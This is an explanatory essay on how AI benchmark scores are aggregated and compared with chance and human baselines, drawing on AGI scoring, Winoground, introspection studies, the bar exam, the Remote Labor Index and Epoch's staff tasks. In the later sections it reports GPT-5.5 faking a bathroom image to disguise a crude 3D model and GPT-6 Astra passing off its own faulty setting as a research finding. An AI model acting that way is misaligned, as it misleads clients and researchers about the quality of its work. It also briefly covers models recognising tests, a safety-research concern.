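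The figure of 50 for GPT-5's working memory seems to be an error. The published scores for its parts add up to 40, which would make the total 57, and Hendrycks and colleagues give 57 on the project's website. The correction would lower the mean by only one point, but it would change the verdict under a majority rule. With a cutoff of 50 percent, GPT-5 passes six of the ten domains if its working memory score is 50, but only five, which is not a majority, if the score is 40. As of August 2026, the website still listed only these two models, so the scores are useful for comparing rules but are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

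Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights and asked whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could count as generally intelligent. But different weights alone wouldn't change the total much. If long-term memory storage counted twice, GPT-5's total would fall from 58 to 53.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changed the formula instead. He argued that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that averaging lets strength in one domain offset complete failure in another. Using the same domain scores, he calculated generalized means for exponents from −1 to 1. He summarized the resulting curve by its average height, which he called the area under the curve. GPT-5 scored 58 on the ordinary mean (exponent 1), 16 on the geometric mean (exponent 0), 0 on the harmonic mean (exponent −1) and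 24 on the area measure.

The 16 and the 24 depend on a technical choice. If any score is zero, the product of all the scores is zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero because of its memory storage alone. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of GPT-5's other nine scores is 0.009072. Multiplying this by the replacement value and taking the tenth root gives the geometric mean:

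| Value used in place of zero | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.000000001 | 7.9% |
| 0.000001 (Fourati) | 15.7% |
| 0.0001 | 24.9% |
| 0.01 | 39.4% |

With a floor of 0.01, the geometric mean rises to 39 percent, or 38.6 with the corrected working-memory score. The harmonic mean rises from 0 to about 9, and the area measure from 24 to about 36.

Fourati describes the floor as the lowest detectable ability. By that definition, 0.01 is easier to defend than 0.000001, because detecting a success rate of one in a million would take roughly a million questions, and a test with 100 questions can't reliably distinguish 1 percent from zero. The choice hardly matters when every score is well above zero. But here the geometric mean more than doubles between a model that scores zero on memory storage and one that scores 1 percent, a difference a user would never notice.

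Fourati supports the 24 by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over mental abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The area measure would also be much further from the puzzle scores with the larger floor.

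His general point holds even when no score is zero. He also lists the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 percent against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). Most of this reversal comes from one benchmark about understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude 36.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest mean by both measures.

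The dispute doesn't affect the verdict on AGI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 percent, and an average can only reach 100 if every domain does. At that cutoff, averaging gives the same verdict as requiring a pass in every subcategory, and so does every generalized mean in between. Fourati's criticism applies to scores below 100, which people read as a measure of how close AGI is. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that these scores could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but 0 on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia.

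### Tests that require every part

Some researchers build a strict rule into the individual tasks. A well-known early example, Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), tested whether language models can work out what other people believe. In a typical story, someone sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to predict what the person thinks is inside. A model could get this right by always naming the label, so Kosinski gave each of his 40 tasks eight versions, including ones in which the person knows the truth and ones with the contents and label swapped. He counted a task as solved only if the model got all eight right.

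GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, and two models from a few months earlier solved 20 percent. If results on the eight versions were independent, these figures would correspond to getting about 96 and 82 percent of single versions right. The strict rule makes the gap look much bigger, as it does with long multiplications, but it is well justified here. The eight versions are all checks on whether a model is using a single skill or a shortcut, so a model that fails the versions in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer shouldn't get credit for passing the others.

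In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents stop when a task is impossible, for example when a user asks them to recover eleven records and only five ever existed. To pass under the strict rule, an agent must recognise the obstacle, avoid making up a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. The relaxed rule doesn't require the correct reason. Under both rules, the agent itself must decide to stop, not the software that supplies its instructions and tools.

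In a baseline test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent recognised the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks (84 percent) but passed under the strict rule in only 26 (41 percent). "The agent notices when a task is impossible" is therefore a different capability claim from "the agent handles impossible tasks properly".

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues set up the surrounding software to abandon impossible tasks automatically. The success rate was 83 percent when they checked only whether a valid notice of abandonment existed. Adding one requirement, a check on who had written the notice, lowered the rate to zero.

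Chen and colleagues are strict within each task but average across tasks. One of their combined scores is the share of all tasks that the agent gets right, counting both impossible tasks it handles properly and ordinary tasks it solves. On a set of customer-service tasks with 64 of each kind, the agent started at 41 percent. An agent that handled every impossible task properly but solved no ordinary ones would be useless, yet it would score 50 percent. In practice, when they tuned the software around the agent on impossible customer-service tasks alone, success on new ordinary tasks fell from 59 to 28 percent, and success on new impossible ones did not improve. Requiring a minimum score on each kind of task would catch this problem.

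### Which rule fits which capability

An all-subcategory rule makes sense when a job needs every part and nothing else can make up for a missing one. A robot that can find a cup and grasp it but can't put it down without breaking it can't lay a table. The rule also suits control questions like Kosinski's. But using it requires evidence that each part is necessary, and a test designer's list of subcategories doesn't provide that. If E in the invented test is a rarely used skill, a low score on E is a poor reason to deny the whole capability.

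An average makes sense when parts can substitute for one another. Whether they can is a factual question, and the answer can change as people find workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how users make up for a model's inability to store new memories by putting very long documents into its prompt, and for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If that is right, a test for long projects needs a separate minimum score for memory storage. For a task that takes an afternoon, a long prompt may be enough, and a zero for storage matters much less.

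Sometimes skill in one subcategory is enough. If an attacker can enter a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, a model that is good at one of these is already dangerous, even if it scores poorly on the other. The relevant number is then the highest score, not the average or the lowest. Most attacks require several steps, each of which can be done in several ways, so a sensible rule would take the highest score among the alternatives for each step and then the lowest of those scores across the steps. This rule could still underestimate the danger, because an accomplice may supply a step the model can't do.

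The majority rule suits claims that a model has most of a loose family of skills, none of which is essential. Someone who plays chess, Go and draughts well but is hopeless at backgammon is still good at board games. The rule also usually prevents one faulty subcategory, perhaps one with mistranslated questions, from deciding the verdict alone. But it ignores how far a score is from the cutoff, so if the cutoff is 60 percent, it treats 59 percent and 0 percent alike.

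Many exams combine rules, as the Irish surgeons did when they required both an overall mark and a pass at half the stations. For AI, a natural combination is a required average plus a lower minimum for each subcategory. With a required average of 60, the invented model would pass if the minimum were 30 and fail if it were 40. Combining the rules avoids the worst results of averaging alone without requiring excellence in every subcategory, but someone still has to justify the minimum.

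### Publishing the profile

Because the right rule depends on the use, there is a strong case for publishing every subcategory score. Readers can then apply their own rule, which they can't do with only a total because the subcategory scores can't be recovered from it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile for this reason.

In *AwarenessBench*, the overall scores of 18 models ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15 functions. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 Thinking averaged about 64, so they would pass a cutoff of 50 on average, but each fell short on at least one function.

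A profile also helps to explain a failure. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models can control a simulated robot arm using camera images. It reports the share of tasks completed alongside nine separate diagnostics of skills such as locating the target and planning a movement. The best model located its target 100 percent of the time and scored 78.9 percent on judging spatial relations, but completed only 54 percent of tasks on average. Someone trying to improve it would know not to start with how it locates targets.

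In the hardest part of the test, models had to put five objects in a basket. The best model placed 61 of 100 objects but never completed a set of five in 20 tries. Reporting only the completed sets would suggest that the model can't do the task, while reporting only the objects placed would suggest that it mostly can. If each placement had independently had a 61 percent chance of success, the model would have completed about 8 percent of the sets on average and had a 17 percent chance of completing none in 20 tries. Its failure to complete any set is therefore weak evidence that it has special difficulty with long sequences.

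Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate alongside the profile, though some people would publish no total at all. An average makes it easier to follow progress over time, and readers who don't get one will often calculate their own, probably with equal weights and without thinking about whether those make sense. A long profile on its own also lets companies and critics quote only the scores that suit them. The profile alone is probably enough unless a purchase or a safeguard depends on the verdict. In that case, the evaluators should also publish a verdict under a rule they chose before seeing the scores.

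## Scores compared with guessing

Every question in the invented test has four possible answers, so a program that picked at random would get about 25 percent right. This is the test's chance baseline, and next to it the model's 35 percent in subcategory E looks much weaker than it does next to zero. A common correction rescales scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100 percent:

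corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance that a guess is correct, the model's score is k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula.

| Subcategory | Score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 86.7% |
| B | 85% | 80.0% |
| C | 75% | 66.7% |
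| D | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| E | 35% | 13.3% |
| Mean | 69.5% | 59.3% |

With a cutoff of 60 percent, the model now fails the average rule by less than a point. It still passes the majority rule, but with three of the five subcategories instead of four. The geometric mean, which penalises low scores more, falls from 66.0 to 49.9 percent.

These verdicts change only if the cutoff stays at 60. On four-option questions, a corrected score of 60 percent equals a raw score of 70, so correcting the scores has the same effect as raising the cutoff by ten points. If the cutoff already allows for guessing, correcting the scores as well would adjust for it twice. The correction is more useful when a test mixes question formats. A score of 70 percent on yes-or-no questions corrects to 40, while 60 percent on four-option questions corrects to 47, so the lower raw score is the better result relative to guessing.

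Few test-takers always either know the answer or guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50 percent on average. Correcting for guessing turns this into 33 percent, even though the model could not identify the right answer to any question. A model with a misconception can score below chance, which makes its corrected score negative.

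### Could a guesser have done as well?

To test a score against chance, evaluators calculate how often a guesser would do at least as well. The probability that a guesser gets exactly k of n questions right is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where p is the chance of guessing a question right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. With 40 questions and p = 0.25, adding up the probabilities for 14 or more right answers gives about 10 percent. Researchers usually want 5 percent or less, which requires at least 16 right answers.

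The score in E is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about E, and also that it knows nothing, since a model that knew 13 percent of the answers would get this score on average. The same score on a longer test would be stronger evidence of knowledge. On 400 questions, a guesser would get 35 percent or more less than once in 100,000 tries.

The calculation changes if the evaluators tested several models and reported only the best score. If 20 models all guessed, the probability that at least one would get 14 or more right is 1 − 0.897^20, or about 89 percent. The best score among the 20 would be 38 percent on average, higher than the model's score. To keep the probability that any of the 20 passes by guessing below 5 percent, the evaluators would have to require at least 19 right answers out of 40.

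The same problem arises when someone tries many prompts on one model and keeps the best. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) proposed comparing the best of t prompts with the average score of the best of t guessers. If one guesser has probability F(k) of getting at most k questions right, the best of t independent guessers has probability F(k)^t. On 100 questions with two options each, this baseline rises from 50 percent for one guesser to 57.5 percent for the best of ten. On 1,000 such questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to raise the baseline to 57.5 percent.

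Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks, using six small language models. Of 288 results, 255 beat the ordinary baseline but only 199 beat the stronger one, so 22 percent of the apparent successes were no better than the luckiest of many guessers. In other researchers' published results, they found that the share was between 3 and 10 percent. The problem seems to be worst for weak models on small tests. The stronger baseline may be somewhat too strict. Different prompts to one model tend to produce the same mistakes, so the best of 200 prompts is less likely to get a high score by luck than the best of 200 independent guessers.

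They also tested how well each baseline predicted whether the chosen prompt would beat guessing on new questions. The ordinary baseline was right 82 percent of the time and the stronger one 79 percent, but the ordinary baseline produced many more false positives. Readers can apply the stronger baseline only if they know how many prompts the evaluators tried, and papers often leave this out.

### Guessers that exploit the test

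A guesser who picks evenly among four options gets 25 percent on average, whatever the answer key looks like. But if B is the right answer to 16 of the 40 questions in E, a program that always answers B would get 40 percent and beat the model. When the answer key is uneven, the share of the most common answer is a better baseline than one divided by the number of options. Test designers can avoid the problem by spreading the right answers evenly among the options.

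The answers to some questions are even easier to guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment on whether language models can inspect their own beliefs. In that experiment, researchers gave models statements that contradicted facts the models knew, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They then measured inside each model how strongly it held each of the two answers, sorted these measurements into three categories, and asked the model to predict the category. The models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, well above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

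Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task but showed it only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". It had no access to the model's beliefs or its reaction to the conflict, yet it scored 48 to 57 percent and matched or beat the model in every comparison. The models had beaten random guessing, but the right baseline in this case is the best score achievable without the capability.

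### How grouping questions moves the baseline

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether AI models understand how word order relates to pictures. It has 400 sets of two images and two captions, and the captions in each set use the same words in a different order. One caption might describe a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. A model rates how well each caption fits each image, which gives four ratings per set.

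The model passes a set on the text score if it rates the right caption higher for both images. It passes on the image score if it rates the right image higher for both captions, and on the group score if it passes on both the text and image scores. With random ratings, the text and image scores each require two independent comparisons to come out right, so chance is 25 percent. For the group score, the two right pairings must get the two highest ratings. There are six possible pairs among the four ratings, each equally likely to be the top two, so chance is one in six, or 16.7 percent. Multiplying the text and image baselines would give 6.25 percent, which is too low because both scores use the same four ratings.

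Thrush and colleagues found that some models beat chance on the text score, but none did on the other two. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) found the same pattern in newer models, such as SigLIP 2 Giant.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL (2022) | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP (2022) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
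| SigLIP 2 Giant (2025) | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

A model can do worse than random guessing if it rates one image in a set higher whatever the caption says. It will then fail that set on the image and group scores, though it can still pass on the text score. Thrush and colleagues suspected this in sets where both images came from the same photo series, on which most models had a group score of zero. "No better than chance" is true of VinVL's group score but a poor summary of what the model could do, because it passed 151 sets on the text score. A guesser would pass about 100, and the difference is far too large to be luck.

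Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that the group score hides ability. Under their matching rule, a model passes a set if its ratings for the two right pairings add up to more than its ratings for the two wrong ones. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.75 to 91.38 percent, above the 85.5 percent that people had scored. But there are only two ways to match two images with two captions, so guessing now gets 50 percent:

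| | Group score | Corrected | Matching rule | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | −7.7% | 67.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 63.7% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

The paper's main point still holds after the correction. With the same ratings, SigLIP-B16, a fairly small model, is below chance on the group score and far above chance under the other rule. The corrected gain is 42 points instead of 57.

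The comparison with people is less convincing because their 85.5 percent comes from the old rule. Any set that passes on either the text or the image score also passes the matching rule, which can be shown by adding up the two comparisons in that score. People passed 89.5 percent of sets on the text score, 88.5 percent on the image score and 85.5 percent on both, so they passed 92.5 percent on at least one. They would therefore get at least 92.5 percent under the matching rule, slightly more than GPT-4.1.

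In response, Zhu and colleagues point out that training a model further on the matchings it has already chosen turns its passes under the new rule into passes under the old one. But this requires knowing which images and captions belong to the same set, and the people in the original study saw only one image and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they could see both images and both captions together.

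*Test-Time Matching* also describes the method it is named after, which repeatedly trains a model on the matchings the model is most confident about, without using the correct answers. This raised SigLIP-B16's score from 67.0 to 72.5 percent. Both figures use the matching rule, so the higher chance baseline can't explain the gain.

### Better than chance but short of the capability

A score can be statistically far above chance and still be very low. Suppose a model knows the answers to 3 percent of 10,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will score about 27 percent, which a pure guesser would almost never reach, but it has not mastered the subject.

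The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests whether language models know what they are and can work out their circumstances, such as whether someone is testing them. Models at the time scored above chance but below a human baseline, so we would conclude that they had some situational awareness if the pass threshold were chance, but that they lacked it if the threshold were the human baseline.

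In their review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) counted the dataset as weak evidence against situational awareness. They also noted that its scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, so it may partly measure general ability. This is a problem for both readings, because a model could beat chance by knowing facts about AI from its training text, and it could fall short of people because the questions are hard in other ways. The second reading has a further weakness, since a model that does worse than people overall may still be good at recognising tests, which is what worries safety researchers most.

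Uuk and colleagues assessed eight properties, and situational awareness was the only one for which the direction of their verdict depended on how strictly they scored the studies. Their evidence covers models up to mid-2025, so it is of little use for judging current ones.

### Rare successes with few false alarms

A low success rate can be good evidence of an ability if success by luck is almost impossible. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces in a model, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity in a new conversation. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way and asked whether the model detected one. To succeed,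 the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then name the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, which would fail almost any cutoff. But it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and Lindsey concluded that it had a limited and highly unreliable form of introspection. The 20 percent comes from the best of many settings. Picking the best can inflate a score, but it can't explain this result. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3 percent, ten successes with 50 concepts would happen by luck only about twice in a million tries.

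False alarms matter as much as successes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the rates of both for three versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the finished assistant; and the assistant after researchers had disabled its tendency to refuse requests.

| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
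|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant, refusals disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% |

A rule that used only the first column, with a cutoff of 30 percent, would pass the base model and fail the assistant, even though the assistant can sometimes tell the two situations apart and the base model can't at all.

The third row also suggests that the assistant's low rate was partly due to elicitation. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from changing only the prompt. Giving a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

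However, getting a model to say yes more often doesn't always help. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images, one change to a model's internal activity led it to identify injected concepts correctly in 38.7 percent of trials under one prompt, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under another prompt, the same change mainly produced false alarms, at a rate of up to 83 percent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model that could learn to name an injected pain state without error. But when researchers simply asked about the state in several ways, its reports exceeded those in matched controls only once, by 2.2 percentage points, which could easily be luck given the number of attempts.

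Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that noticing an injection and knowing what it contains are different abilities. At the best setting for each ability, a large Qwen model noticed 54 percent of injections but named the right concept in only 14 percent of trials. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. They argue that models notice something unusual and then guess what it is, and that the guess is sometimes right because the injection makes the concept more likely to come up.

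Lederman and Mahowald's controls also raise the baseline. The Qwen model gave no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. But at one of the settings where it seemed to detect injections best, the injection also led it to say that it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials. For a plain yes, the fair baseline at that setting is therefore closer to 29 percent than to zero. Lederman and Mahowald still found a higher rate of yes answers to the question about injections. In Opus 4.1, Lindsey found no rise in yes answers to unrelated questions.

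Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer, they failed to distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd.

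Zou, Sun and colleagues reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) that detecting an internal change can itself be introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. In their test, a model had to identify which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, or report that none had. Three models picked the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, against 10 percent for guessing. These rates are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random. False alarms were also common. With one set of answer labels, a Llama model reported an injection in 87 percent of the trials that had none.

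Both sides accept that some models do better than guessing at detecting injections. They disagree about whether introspection also requires a model to represent its own state as a state, so a higher score on the same test wouldn't settle the dispute.

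## Scores compared with people

The lower reference point for a test score is the score expected from guessing, and the upper one is usually human performance. A claim that a model is "human-level" or "better than experts" relies on a human bar, a cutoff based on how a particular group of people performed under particular conditions. Many such claims leave out the group or the conditions, although either can determine whether the model passes.

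### What a human bar has to specify

Evaluators first have to choose which people to compare the AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A wide sample captures the range of human ability, but many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire only as adults and through schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult". A hospital deciding whether to let a model read X-rays would want to compare it with radiologists, a far higher standard than either.

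Someone must then turn many people's results into one number. Suppose nine equally able people take the invented test of 200 questions, and each has a 65 percent chance of getting any question right, independently of the others:

| Human result used as the bar | Score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 65% |
| Best of the nine | about 70% |
| Questions that at least five get right | 83% |
| Questions that at least one gets right | over 99.9% |

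The invented model's score of 69.5 percent is higher than the average person's, roughly equal to the best person's and far below the group's. In this example, the gap between the average and best person is due only to luck. It would usually be wider in a real group, because the members differ in ability. But real people also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain less from pooling their answers.

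Comparing an AI with the best people can hide how skilled it is. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent of runs in the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty, but only 17 percent at the hardest. Top human players win an estimated 85 percent at the hardest difficulty. Astra is clearly worse than they are, but we can't tell from this how it compares with an ordinary player.

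People and models should also be tested under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving both the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The grammar study that Lampinen re-examined did not do this, since the people had received training and the models had not. Time and pay should match too where they affect effort. People who earn the same whatever they answer may hurry and score lower, which would lower a pass threshold based on their scores.

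Evaluators can also compare effort instead of success. In ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a player works out unfamiliar environments, one human baseline is the number of actions people need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat this baseline on 96 percent of levels. A model could meet this baseline while using far more time or money than a person would.

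Readers can judge a pass threshold based on human performance only if the evaluators describe how they measured that performance. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for grading AI tests, gives 15 points for stating how well people did and how the designers measured it, 10 for the result alone and 5 for a passing mention. It also covers whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for evaluators to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough for a sound comparison of models with people.

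### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in the top 10 percent of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers. GPT-4's score was 297 out of 400. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted that score for the sake of argument and asked which candidates GPT-4 had outscored.

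The 90th percentile came from approximate figures for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and people who repeat the exam tend to score lower than those taking it for the first time. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | near the 90th percentile | |
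| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

If "human-level" means scoring better than half of the group, GPT-4 reaches it on the whole exam against the first three groups but not against the last. On the essays, it falls short against all three groups with an estimate.

The drop between the last two rows is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model beats a share r of a group, and we then remove everyone below a pass mark that a share q of the group reached. If the model itself is above the pass mark, it now beats a share

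1 − (1 − r) / q

of those who remain. With r = 0.62, the result is 0.48 if q is about 0.73. Martínez's two estimates therefore fit together if roughly 73 percent of first-time candidates pass.

The choice of group also affected how fast AI seemed to be improving. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th percentile on the bar exam, so the gain was 80 percentile points. Martínez pointed out in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that the gain on the LSAT, the admission test for law schools, was 40. He thought the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer.

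VnExpress reported in *Stellar or so-so?* that the researchers who had given GPT-4 the bar exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. But they may not have been responsible for the percentile. Fast Company Middle East noted that bar results don't come with percentiles and that these researchers had not published one, and Martínez implied that OpenAI may have calculated it.

Martínez seems right about the comparison groups, since a group made up largely of people who have failed before is an odd standard for "top 10 percent". But his correction doesn't change the claim that GPT-4 would have passed, since about 48 percent of the people who passed had scored lower. The pass mark is fixed, so this result doesn't depend on the mix of candidates in a given month.

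### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, compares an AI with one person at a time rather than with a whole group, as a percentile does. It uses 240 finished projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who had worked 2,341 hours there on average. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

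An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare the two results and vote on whether the agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects out of 240. At about the same time, AI models were near parity with people on OpenAI's GDPval test, which covered tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. Both tests compared AI with professionals. The Remote Labor Index required whole projects, often with drawings, video or 3D models, and one serious flaw was enough to fail. Some agents made web games that worked but looked amateurish. These failed, but they would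 have passed if the threshold had been a working game.

Scoring by dollar value instead of by number of projects lowers the result further. Manus completed work worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 percent. The ranking also changes. Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1 percent against 1.7) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gave 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Four months later, the results table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

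The human bar stayed the same during this time, but agents received more help. For the July results, they had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts, so part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent may come from better elicitation. The budget was also larger, at up to $150 per project for Fable 5. An agent that spent all of it would save a client only $50 on the median project.

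The verdict also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the model was crude. The automated judge still ranked the models mostly correctly, so it could help track progress.

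The human evaluators in the original study agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails, since two evaluators who each passed a random 3 percent of projects would agree 94 percent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree about a model that passes 41 percent, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

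A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean "less than half as good as a professional", because another professional wouldn't score 100 percent. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did all 240 projects, evaluators should prefer each freelancer's work about equally often. The second freelancer would then lose at most half of the comparisons and score between 50 and 100 percent, depending on how often the evaluators saw no difference. The score could be a little lower if freelancers had sold the researchers their best work. Researchers could find out what score counts as parity by having other professionals redo a sample of the projects.

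The 41.3 percent figure also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of remote work, because the projects exclude work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, as well as some kinds that are hard to evaluate, such as back-end programming.

### Employees and contractors at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI used its own staff as the standard. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and researching data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

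Epoch graded the results with a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) nevertheless counted every task as failed, because they would hand a task over to AI only at a score of 100 percent. They also warn against reading 65 percent as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

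In the next round, Hong (2026) similarly found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 would have passed if the threshold had been an average score of 80 percent.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not that of an employee, when analysing a data centre, so whether their work passed depended on which of the two set the threshold. A company that already pays contractors for such analyses could reasonably use the lower threshold.

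The choice of tasks also contributed to the "none" in the headline. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably on most first tries. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test informative about what remains difficult, but it also means that "no model passed any task" describes only the tasks Epoch kept. A fuller list of Epoch's work would have included at least one success.

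Fable 5.2 matched a professional on 41.3 percent of freelance projects but met Epoch's employee standard on none of Epoch's tasks. These results are compatible. A freelancer's brief describes a self-contained product, while several of Epoch's tasks required judgement about which experiment would be informative or what mattered in the results. Epoch also failed any agent that missed one item on its list, even if a freelancer would have missed it too.

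### Percentiles of skilled adults

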